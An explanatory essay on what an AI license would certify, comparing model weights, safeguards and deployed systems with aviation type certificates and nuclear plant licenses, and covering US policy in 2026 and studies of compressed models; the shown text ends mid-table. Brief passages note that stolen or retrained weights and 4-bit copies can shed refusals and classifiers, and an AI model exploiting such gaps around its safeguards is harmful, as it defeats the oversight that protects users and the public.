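# What counts as the certified artifact when licensing an AI model

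## What could an AI license approve?

An AI license would be a government's permission to train, release or operate an AI model, or a product built on one. Governments already license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and since 2023 a number of legislators and researchers have wanted something similar for the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Any such scheme has to specify what it approves. Aviation regulators approve a design, with its drawings and specifications, while nuclear regulators license a particular plant. An AI product such as ChatGPT has no obvious counterpart to either. It consists of a large file of learned numbers, some written instructions, filters, ordinary software and connections to outside services. These parts change at different speeds and often belong to different companies, so permission for "the model" could cover one part or all of them.

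### Who or what holds the permission

A license is permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid. A certificate is a document in which an authority attests that a person, an organization or an object meets a standard. Approval is the general word for the decision to grant either one. People use these terms loosely. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules and decisions, counts permits, certificates, approvals and registrations as licenses.

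More turns on what the authority examined. In aviation, a pilot's certificate attests to one person's skill, while an airline's certificate covers an organization, with its maintenance, training and procedures. A type certificate covers a thing, namely a model of aircraft, whoever flies it. (A company holds the type certificate, but the regulator's engineers studied the airplane.)

Proposals for AI licensing have drawn on all of these. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the development of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and suggested that each stage could have its own license. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and its partner OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. The data center license covers a facility. The training license mostly covers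 an organization's conduct, such as its security and testing. The regulator has to identify a particular model only at deployment, and even there Smith wanted the license to include duties such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, which happens in software outside the model.

A regulator could avoid the problem of naming the certified artifact by licensing only the organization. Smith's argument gives some support for licensing at least the organization, since a thief can steal a model before it is deployed, when a deployment license would come too late. But users can't tell from a company's license whether the assistant running today is the one that was tested. For them to know that, the approval has to specify which system it covers.

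### The certified artifact and its three jobs

The certified artifact is the thing an approval names. The evaluators tested this artifact, so their results apply only to it. Every copy must match it, which engineers call conformity. The approval holder needs permission to change any part of the artifact but can change anything else freely.

Of these jobs, testing is best done on a broad artifact, because a product's behavior depends on all its parts, while comparing copies is easiest with a narrow, exact one, ideally a single file. Suppose a regulator tests an assistant with all its filters running but lists only the underlying model on the certificate. The operator can then switch the filters off and still hold a valid approval. If the regulator lists every part instead, the operator has to reapply even after correcting a typo in the instructions.

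### One request through a deployed assistant

Suppose an employee asks a company's coding assistant to find out why the payroll program crashes and fix it. The steps that follow differ in detail between products, but most products have some version of each.

Software first puts a system prompt in front of the employee's words. The prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to work only on company code and never reveal salaries. The business that built the assistant usually writes it, although in ChatGPT and similar apps the model's developer does. Anyone with access to the prompt can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

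A separate AI system called a classifier may then check the request. Classifiers can also check answers. A classifier can block or reroute requests or answers, for instance to a weaker model. The developer normally runs the classifier and can retrain it or change how suspicious a request must look before the classifier acts.

Next come the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file that can be copied. The computer uses them to give every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment) a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. Sampling settings control the draw. The best known is temperature, T, which enters the formula like this:

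probability of word *i* = exp(score of *i* / T) ÷ sum of exp(score of *j* / T) over all words *j*

If two candidate words have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at a temperature of 0.5, even though the weights are identical. Newer products add a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's new models scored higher on one hacking benchmark as this setting increased. A regulator testing whether a model crosses a capability threshold therefore has to specify the settings as well as the weights.

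To find the bug, the model has to read the payroll code, but it cannot open a file itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, and software around the model opens the file and feeds the contents back in. This software, called scaffolding, lets the model plan, remember, call tools and work in several steps. The loop may run dozens of times before the employee sees an answer. The business that built the assistant, or a supplier, maintains the scaffolding and updates it like any other software. The tools often belong to other parties, and may include a code repository, a search engine or a payroll vendor's system. Their owners can change them without telling the model's developer, and a web page that the assistant reads may change between one request and the next.

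Last, a second classifier may check the answer. OpenAI describes such a system for GPT-5.6, the model family it released in the summer of 2026. Classifiers evaluate the output as the model produces it. If they detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system can pause while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If that model finds the answer disallowed, the system withholds it. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account.

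All these protections are safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse or harm, but not all of them are in the model's weights. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, and that safeguard is in the weights, while the output classifiers are outside them. For the two stronger models in the family, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which read the model's internal signals as it runs. An activation classifier is a separate component, but it is trained on signals from particular weights, so a developer who changes the weights has to check it again.

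| Part | Who usually controls it | How often it changes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Weeks to months between versions |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The business or the user | With any request |
| System prompt | The business, or the developer in its own apps | Days to weeks |
| Classifiers | The developer | Days to weeks, sooner after a new attack |
| Scaffolding | The business or a software supplier | Days to weeks |
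| Tools and outside data | Third parties | At any moment |

The intervals are rough and vary from company to company. Open-weight models are a large exception to the first row, because anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer no longer controls them.

### Three candidates

The table suggests three places to draw the line around an approval.

The narrowest thing a license could approve is the weights alone. They are a single artifact with one owner, and two copies can be checked for an exact match. The license would cover refusals the model learned in training, but not sampling settings, classifiers or tools.

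A wider approval would cover the weights, the system prompt and the safeguards around them. These are roughly the parts of the product that the developer can put together, test and switch off by itself. But a business that rents access to a model usually writes its own system prompt, and OpenAI is working with large customers on safety controls that the customers would operate.

The broadest thing a license could approve is the deployed system, which is the weights plus everything around them in use, including safeguards, scaffolding, tools and access rules. This comes closest to what actually fixes the payroll program or leaks the salaries. But it changes constantly, and some of its parts belong to companies that haven't applied for a license. If the employer connected the assistant to its bank, an approval of the deployed system would no longer describe what was running, while an approval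 of the weights would be unaffected.

A product name does not work as a fourth candidate. GPT-5.6 comes as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, each with its own safeguards and so its own configuration (the particular combination of weights, settings, safeguards, scaffolding and tools). OpenAI describes the names as lasting tiers of capability that can advance on their own schedules, so a certificate for "Sol" could end up covering weights that did not exist when the regulator signed it.

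### Where US policy stands

The United States has no AI licensing law, though members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier models. It does have an executive order and a practice that has developed alongside it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to pick those partners. The order does not define "model". Its section on frontier models also states that none of this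 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

The release of GPT-5.6 strained the arrangement within the month. On June 12 the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both products off the market. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies had access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" the participants with the government, and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

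The preview lasted about two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A source then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which OpenAI set for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Axios did not report which configuration the center tested or whether the classifiers were running during the tests, so if this was an approval, the artifact it covered is unknown.

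The voluntary framework that the order called for was ready in early August. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through it on August 4 with companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish it, so public knowledge of it comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the last two criteria are not clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access even for the company's own employees. Open models are exempt, although officials told the industry that they might extend the framework to them, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

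According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions. A late version is more likely to have its final training and perhaps its safeguards, so the tests would be closer to testing what the public gets. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a company must then release the same version, or must return for another review if it changes the model afterwards. The framework therefore seems to do only the first job of a certified artifact, which is to identify what is tested. A Tech Policy Press list of what a review should include covers both detecting significant changes after the initial training and examining how a company releases the model.

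Critics on both the left and the right still call the result licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Adam Conner argues the same at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a license but bases the argument on the sequence, in which the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat and two weeks later OpenAI held back its launch when asked. Lawyers had expected gentler pressure. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to harden into expected standards. At another firm, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government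 Access*, found no penalty in the order for staying out, but thought that companies that did so might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

The White House has the stronger legal position, since the order creates no duty to ask permission. But it is harder to accept "voluntary" as a description of what happened in June and July. OpenAI had planned an open launch and delayed it at the government's request, just after the government had forced a competitor's products off the market. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Even if this arrangement is a de facto license, it lacks most of what a license normally contains, including published criteria and a statement of what is being licensed.

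In September, a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported the request and noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as one of the unanswered questions.

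## What do an aircraft type certificate and a nuclear plant license fix?

Unlike the officials who tested GPT-5.6, aviation and nuclear regulators must state exactly what they approve, because their approvals carry legal force and can last for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design and then checks that each aircraft matches it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses one plant at one site, together with the rules for running it. Both agencies approve hardware only with limits on its use, and those limits would be the hardest part for an AI regulator to copy.

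### The type design and the type certificate

A type design is the technical description of a model of aircraft, engine or propeller. Its legal definition is in section 21.31 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the published collection of US agency rules. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an online edition of the aviation rules, lists the contents:

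- the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration and design features, with an index of them
- information on the dimensions, materials and manufacturing processes that determine structural strength
- the airworthiness limitations, such as mandatory inspection intervals and replacement times for parts that wear out
- any other data an inspector needs to judge later products of the same type by comparison, including their noise, fuel efficiency and emissions

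The type design must be complete enough for an inspector to compare it with an aircraft built ten years later and find any difference. It also includes airworthiness limitations, which are less obviously part of a design. Because of these limitations, an aircraft can depart from what the FAA approved simply by flying too long with the same part.

The type certificate covers more than the type design. Under section 21.41, it also includes the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations with which the FAA recorded compliance, and any other conditions that the rules prescribe for the product. The regulations belong on the list because they change. The FAA generally applies the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied, and it writes special conditions for novel features that those rules do not adequately cover. Readers can therefore see from the certificate which standard the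 aircraft met. An AI approval would similarly need to name the version of each evaluation, because evaluations can go out of date within months and a pass means little if the version is unknown.

To issue a type certificate, the FAA has to find that both the design and an actual product meet the rules. The manufacturer submits the type design with test reports and calculations, builds test aircraft, and states in writing that they conform to the design. Once it has shown that an aircraft conforms, it may not change that aircraft before the FAA's test without permission. This restriction ties the test results to the certificate by preventing the FAA from testing one aircraft and approving another. The flight tests for reliability take at least 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours for most others.

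### From a design to a single aircraft

A type certificate does not allow anyone to fly. The factory normally needs a production certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate.

The production certificate approves how a manufacturer builds its products. To get one, a manufacturer must hold the type certificate or a license to use it, and must describe in writing a quality system that ensures every product matches the approved design. In the eCFR text, that system includes procedures for using only current, approved drawings, checking what suppliers deliver, isolating parts that don't conform, and dealing with faulty parts that have already left the factory. The manufacturer must also flight-test each aircraft it produces, unless the aircraft will be exported unassembled. The FAA attaches a record that lists the type certificate number and model of every product the factory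 may build. A company can start building with only a type certificate, but it must normally obtain the production certificate within six months.

The airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, and the owner applies for it. An FAA order from 2015 gives the two legal conditions: the aircraft must conform to its type certificate and be in a condition for safe operation. It conforms when its configuration and installed components match the drawings, specifications and other data in the type certificate, together with any approved alterations. The owner of a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate is entitled to the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. In practice the agency relies heavily on the factory's quality system. The airworthiness certificate remains valid as long as the aircraft stays on the US register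 and mechanics maintain and alter it according to the rules, unless the owner surrenders the certificate or the FAA withdraws it.

Whether each of these documents can be transferred depends on what it attests to. Boeing can sell a type certificate or license it to another manufacturer, but it cannot transfer a production certificate, because that attests to a particular organization's methods. An airworthiness certificate goes to the new owner with the aircraft.

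### One data sheet, line by line

The data sheet is the part of a type certificate that an outsider can most easily read. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. A20WE* (2016) covers the Boeing 747. It runs to 75 pages, and its entries for the original passenger version, the 747-100, include these:

| Line | Entry for the 747-100 |
|---|---|
| Holder | The Boeing Company |
| Approval date | December 30, 1969 |
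| Engines | Four Pratt & Whitney JT9D engines, in any of six versions |
| Engine limits | For the JT9D-3 version, 43,500 pounds of thrust for up to five minutes at takeoff and 36,400 pounds continuously |
| Speed limit | 375 knots or 92% of the speed of sound |
| Maximum altitude | 45,100 feet |
| Weight and balance | See the approved flight manual and loading manual, by document number |
| Minimum crew | Pilot, copilot and flight engineer, plus flight attendants at certain exits when there are passengers |
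| Maximum passengers | 550 with five pairs of large exits on the main deck, 440 with four |
| Eligible aircraft | Serial numbers, such as 19637 to 19661 |

Only some of these lines describe the machine. The speed, altitude and thrust limits restrict what pilots may do with it, and the crew line specifies who has to be on board. For weight and balance the sheet simply points to manuals, which brings those documents into the approval without reprinting them. (The engines also have type certificates of their own.)

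The FAA ties the number of passengers allowed on the upper deck to specific protective equipment. Boeing's customers could seat eight people there with one exit, or 16 with an improved escape slide and a smoke barrier. The limit rises to 24 if the plane also has a straight stairway and a slide that works in a 25-knot wind, and to 45 under special conditions. An AI regulator could similarly allow a model to answer advanced biology questions only while a particular classifier is running.

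One certificate number covers 14 series of the Boeing 747, up to the 747-8. The 747SP is 47 feet shorter than the 747-100 and has a taller tail, while the 747-200F is a freighter with a cargo door in its nose. Each series has its own section with an approval date and a list of serial numbers, so the shared name causes no confusion. Most sections also describe how the series differs from an earlier one. An AI certificate for "Sol" could work similarly if the regulator added a dated entry for each new set of weights. Long-lived certificates also carry a risk, as with the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as a change to a design from the 1960s.

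The FAA also tracks versions of the sheet itself. This one is Revision 58, and its front page gives a revision number for every page, which shows that some pages had not changed since Revision 44. Other countries keep their own sheets. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00128 for Boeing 787* (2026), also for an American aircraft, reached its second issue in August.

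Even so, some of the FAA's own staff have misread data sheets, assuming that the main body was binding and the notes at the end were only reminders. The FAA's 2015 order corrected this by stating that the whole sheet is binding and requiring writers to mark any optional or recommended material. AI developers already publish long documents about their models that mix test results, promises and general description. A regulator that attached such a document to an approval would have to mark which sentences the developer must obey.

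### How software enters the type design

Modern airliners depend on software, so drawings of metal parts cannot define them completely. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) list six items that the type design of airborne software must contain at least. Four of them are the requirements, a description of the design, the source code that engineers write, and the executable object code, which is converted from the source code and runs on the computer. The other two are a configuration index, which identifies the exact versions of all this, and an accomplishment summary, which records how the developer met the software standard.

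That standard is usually DO-178C. The standards body RTCA first published the document in 1981 and released the current version in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the aviation rules.

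Before an official test, an inspector checks that the files came from the developer's controlled library and that staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading the software. The inspector also verifies the version number and any data integrity checks inside the equipment. When the FAA tests a whole aircraft, a further inspection confirms that the correct version is on board and starts properly. An AI regulator could use most of this procedure for a model's weights.

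The resemblance ends when FAA reviewers try to understand the software. They can trace a requirement through the design and the source code to the object code, and from there to the tests. If the requirement is that an alarm sounds below a certain speed, a reviewer can read the lines of source code that make this happen.

An AI model's refusal to help build a weapon comes from training, which adjusted billions of numbers at once, rather than from a line of code an engineer wrote. Those numbers, called weights, are comparable to executable object code, but they have no readable source code behind them. The training data and training program are the closest equivalent, but a reviewer could not tell how the model behaves by reading them, and running the training again would rarely produce exactly the same weights. Aviation therefore offers AI regulators a good way to identify software, but they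 would have to rely much more on testing the finished product to be confident in what it does.

### What a nuclear license names

A US nuclear license names a company, a reactor, its location and its maximum permitted power. A company can get one in two long-standing ways. Under Part 50 of the NRC's rules, it first obtains a construction permit and later an operating license. Under Part 52, it can obtain a combined license, which covers both stages, but it may not operate the reactor until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets acceptance criteria written into the license. For Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC made that finding in August 2022, ten years after issuing the license.

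The license incorporates technical specifications, which are the plant's detailed operating limits. Section 50.36 sets out their contents. Safety limits protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and operators must shut the reactor down if it exceeds a limit. Limiting conditions for operation specify which equipment must work, and how well, for the reactor to run. Surveillance requirements prescribe tests and inspections to confirm that these conditions are met. The specifications also cover important design features, such as materials and geometry, and administrative matters, such as management, procedures and record-keeping.

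If one of a nuclear plant's two emergency diesel generators breaks down, the reactor still has power from the grid but has lost a backup. A typical specification gives the operators 72 hours to repair the generator before they must begin to shut the reactor down. The plant's approval therefore covers how it may run while some equipment is temporarily out of service. An AI approval that lists an output classifier would need a similar rule for how long the assistant may keep answering when the classifier fails.

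These limits come from the final safety analysis report, which can run to thousands of pages. In it, the company describes the plant and calculates what would happen in a range of accidents. If the calculation assumes that a pump delivers a certain flow, the technical specifications require the operators to keep the pump able to deliver it. The company has to update the report regularly so that it still describes the actual plant.

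License conditions add further duties. Some are specific to one plant, such as fire protection duties. Others apply to all plants by regulation, including minimum numbers of licensed operators on each shift. The staffing rule, like the crew line on the 747 data sheet, makes people part of what the government approved.

In its license renewal rules, the NRC calls the whole collection a plant's "current licensing basis." It consists of the requirements that apply to the plant, the company's written commitments on how to meet them, and the plant's design basis as recorded in its latest safety analysis report. Orders, exemptions, license conditions and technical specifications are all part of it. A letter in which the company promises the NRC a new inspection can also become part of it, so the licensing basis grows over the plant's life, and two reactors that started out identical may have quite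 different ones after 30 years.

AI developers make many public promises about monitoring and security. Under the nuclear approach, a promise the developer made to the regulator in writing would become part of the recorded basis for the license, and the regulator could check whether the developer still kept it.

### A reactor design without a site

Part 52 also lets the NRC approve a reactor design separately from any particular plant. The NRC issues this design certification as a regulation, and it does not allow anyone to build or run a plant. The designer doesn't know where customers will build, so it bases its application on assumed site conditions, such as the strongest wind and the worst earthquake the plant must withstand. A company that wants to use the design then applies for a license and shows that conditions at its site fall within those assumptions. The NRC does not reopen most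 of the questions it settled when it certified the design.

The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design in 2006 and approved an amended version in 2011. Early in 2012, it issued combined licenses for Vogtle Units 3 and 4, which use the amended version.

A reactor design certification is much like an aircraft type certificate, but it leaves more to review for each unit built. A new 747 from an approved factory gets its airworthiness certificate almost automatically, while a new AP1000 reactor needs its own license, with a review of the site, the company and its plans for operation. Part of the reason is that a reactor's risks depend on local earthquakes, floods and population, whereas an airliner has to cope with conditions everywhere it may fly. Airliners are also built in larger numbers. Boeing built more than 1,500 747s, while the United States has fewer than a hundred operating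 power reactors.

In an October 2026 rule, the NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 so that companies can draw on earlier authorizations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). The NRC also makes its own safety evaluation, so a company can reuse the earlier evidence but still needs the NRC to authorize the commercial plant. The same principle would suit AI products built on a shared model. A business could rely on the developer's test results if it listed how its own prompt, tools and users differed from those in the tests.

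### Part 53 and the changes still to come

The NRC finalized another licensing route, Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline Congress had set, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The NRC wrote it mainly for advanced reactors, because the older rules assume reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 took effect on April 29 and is optional. Parts 50 and 52 remain in place, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Part 53 gives developers more freedom in design but requires them to build robust risk models to show that their designs meet safety criteria, according to another law firm's account, Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

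Part 53 changes how an applicant proves safety much more than it changes what a license covers. A license still covers operation. Campbell (2026) pointed out in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* that the holder of an operating or combined license must maintain programs to control radioactive releases and monitor the environment.

The older routes may soon change as well. On July 1 the NRC proposed a rule that would amend Parts 50, 52, 53 and several others, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The rule would change how companies site, license, modify and operate plants, and the NRC also wants it to lengthen license renewals. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported in August that the final version should appear in December.

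### Which AI approval each one resembles

Among the candidates for an AI approval, the weights alone are closest to an aircraft type design, since both serve as the reference for many copies. But a type certificate also includes operating limits, such as maximum speeds. An AI regulator that followed aviation faithfully would therefore add permitted settings, required safeguards and conditions of use to the weights. The resulting approval would be close to the middle candidate, which covers the weights, system prompt and safeguards.

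A nuclear operating license is closer to an approval of the deployed system because it covers a particular installation, including its equipment, staff, procedures and commitments. In the payroll example, the business running the coding assistant would hold the license, which would cover both the model and the assistant's access to the company's files.

AI is easier to license than aircraft in one respect, because copies of a weights file are identical. A factory builds each aircraft separately, so no two are quite the same, and most of the production certificate exists to keep the differences small. An AI regulator would have little reason to inspect how a developer copies the weights. It could focus instead on the prompt, classifiers and tools, which differ between products.

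The limits on use are a much bigger problem. A 747 pilot can tell from the instruments when the aircraft is approaching a speed or altitude limit. Test pilots fly to the edge of the permitted range, and physics gives engineers good reason to expect safe behavior within it. An AI assistant has no comparable range. The same product may fix a payroll program, draft a contract and explain a chemical reaction within an hour, and a small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. An approval could restrict the assistant to company code, but no instrument measures how close a request is to that limit, so enforcing it would depend on a classifier, which can make mistakes.

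Some limits for AI would be closer to those on the 747 sheet. A regulator can specify which tools an assistant may call, how many steps it may take without a person's consent, how long it may reason and who may have access. Ordinary software can count or enforce all of these without interpreting what the user wants. These limits would not stop a user from getting a dangerous answer in a single reply, so they are better suited to risks from an assistant's actions than to risks from the information it gives.

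The nuclear approach would also be hard to apply to AI because of the number of deployments. The NRC can license each reactor separately and station its own inspectors at every operating plant, but thousands of businesses may build products on one AI model. A regulator could probably give a nuclear-style review only to a small number of deployments, such as those with access to power grids or weapons laboratories.

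## Could the approval attach to the weights alone?

If an approval covered only the weights, the regulator would test one file, record which file it was, and let the developer run or sell exact copies of it. The rest of the system could change without a new approval.

Approving the weights alone is simple, mainly because a weights file can be identified exactly. A standard calculation reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which will almost certainly change if even one number in the file does. The certificate could list the fingerprint, as the 747 data sheet lists serial numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file could repeat the calculation to check that it matches. It is harder to check what a company is running on its own servers. A deployed assistant has no such fingerprint, because its tools and web pages change.

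The weights also contain most of what makes a model useful or dangerous. During training, a model may learn a great deal of virology or become good at finding software flaws, and a system prompt can do little to give a weak model those skills. Good scaffolding can improve results considerably, but only if the model is already capable.

A thief who copies the weights gets these abilities without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early case for licensing frontier models, lists rapid proliferation among the main reasons to regulate them, because it lets people get around safeguards.

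The case for approving the weights alone is strongest for open-weight models, because the regulator has little else to approve. The developer controls only the weights, and only until it publishes them. Users can then delete the recommended system prompt and leave out the classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can recall the copies after release. If an approval required a classifier, many copies would not match it from the first day.

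### Salvador's type certificate for models

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) outlined a possible AI version of the FAA's type certification. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to use more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Salvador wrote that the focus was "precisely the model itself", not the systems and applications built on it. The process would have two major approval gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment.

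To pass the first gate, the developer describes the model's design, its training data and the planned deployment. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, and shows that its safety measures and data centers are good enough for a model of that ability. If the agency accepts this, it authorizes the training. No weights exist yet, so the approval attaches to a plan and to the data centers named in it. The developer then tests each checkpoint during training. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its predictions, and the agency can demand more security or pause the training.

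The second approval is for a finished model. During training, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements and a plan for testing each one. The developer then hands over the final version and carries out the tests. The agency has full access to the weights and repeats a sample of the tests, which it may choose in secret. If the model passes, the agency issues a "model deployment card" that sets out how the developer may deploy it, and any other deployment is illegal.

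Under Salvador's proposal, a developer that changed the weights during this phase by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) would have to repeat a large sample of the tests. After approval, the developer would have to notify the agency before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem. The product could stay on the market while the agency had some of the tests repeated.

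But the deployment card covers more than the weights. It can require outside monitoring, human oversight and shutdown procedures, and a model that fails one requirement can still be approved for a narrower use. Salvador's certificate therefore names a model and sets conditions on its deployment, much as the FAA sets speed and altitude limits. It does not cover the products that other companies build with the model. A developer's card could permit sales to businesses, but the agency would not assess a coding assistant that one of those businesses had connected to its payroll.

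### How laws and bills define a model

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to publish safety information but not to seek approval. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, defines the term in almost the same words. It would license the independent organizations that assess the largest developers, but not the models themselves.

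The House bill defines "model weight" separately, as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. The bill therefore treats the weights as part of a model, but it does not specify the other parts. It counts unauthorized access to the weights, tampering with them, or stealing them as a critical safety incident.

Counting training operations is a way to decide which models a law covers, but it would be a poor way to identify an approved model. A model that refuses dangerous requests and a copy that someone has retrained to answer them can have almost the same count, because the retraining takes little computing. The threshold also misses important models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took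 fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The House bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used broader language in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025), which defines an AI system as a "particular model, program, or tool". That could describe the weights, a finished app or almost anything in between. But the bill's main duties apply only to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers train models, not the ordinary programs around them, so the threshold points back to the trained model.

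The Senate bill would require developers of such systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, which includes publishing the weights. Those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department could demand the weights, the code, the training data and "the interface engine or other implementation" of the system. The bill does not define that last phrase, which probably includes the software through which people use the model. The senators apparently expected the testers to need more than the weights. The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but does not require the model to pass, so it too leaves open what an approval would apply to.

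The First Amendment may give US lawmakers another reason to focus on weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that it likely protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with the academic, treating source code that programmers write and discuss as a form of expression. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only machines use. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code because engineers do not exchange ideas by discussing billions of individual numbers.

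If Mark and Scher are right, a license for weights would be easier to defend in court than a license for training methods. A system prompt might be harder to regulate than either, because people write it in ordinary language. But the law is unsettled. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and other courts have found that code can be both functional and expressive. Mark and Scher also think that an approval scheme with proper procedures would probably survive even if the First Amendment applied, so the constitutional argument favors licensing the weights but isn't decisive.

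### Compressed copies of approved weights

Many people never run the original weights. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, and quantization rounds them to a coarser scale to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, and cloud companies also compress models to cut costs.

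A compressed copy has a new fingerprint, so a strict license for the original would not cover it. The regulator could extend the approval to compressed copies if they behaved like the original, but several studies from 2026 found that they often do not.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, the copy of a Qwen model produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. In another, the copy of a Llama model complied with 34.8% of harmful requests, down from 45.0%. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like attacks, so it had not simply become safer. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

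Kaya then made random changes to the original Qwen and Llama models, equal in size to those made by the compression, and the average effect was close to zero. The pattern of rounding therefore mattered more than its size. A different 4-bit method, applied to the same two models, caused no significant shift in either. A regulator therefore cannot write a general rule that 4-bit copies are acceptable.

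Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the problem. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with less compressed baselines. In nine of them, writing quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst, a version of a small Llama model, scored better on quality than the original, so a company that checked only writing quality would have approved it.

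Refusals are not the only behavior at stake. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The questions never contained enough information to answer, so the right response was always that the answer was unknown. The researchers took the questions on which the original model had never chosen the stereotyped answer, and counted how many drew at least one such answer after compression:

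| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
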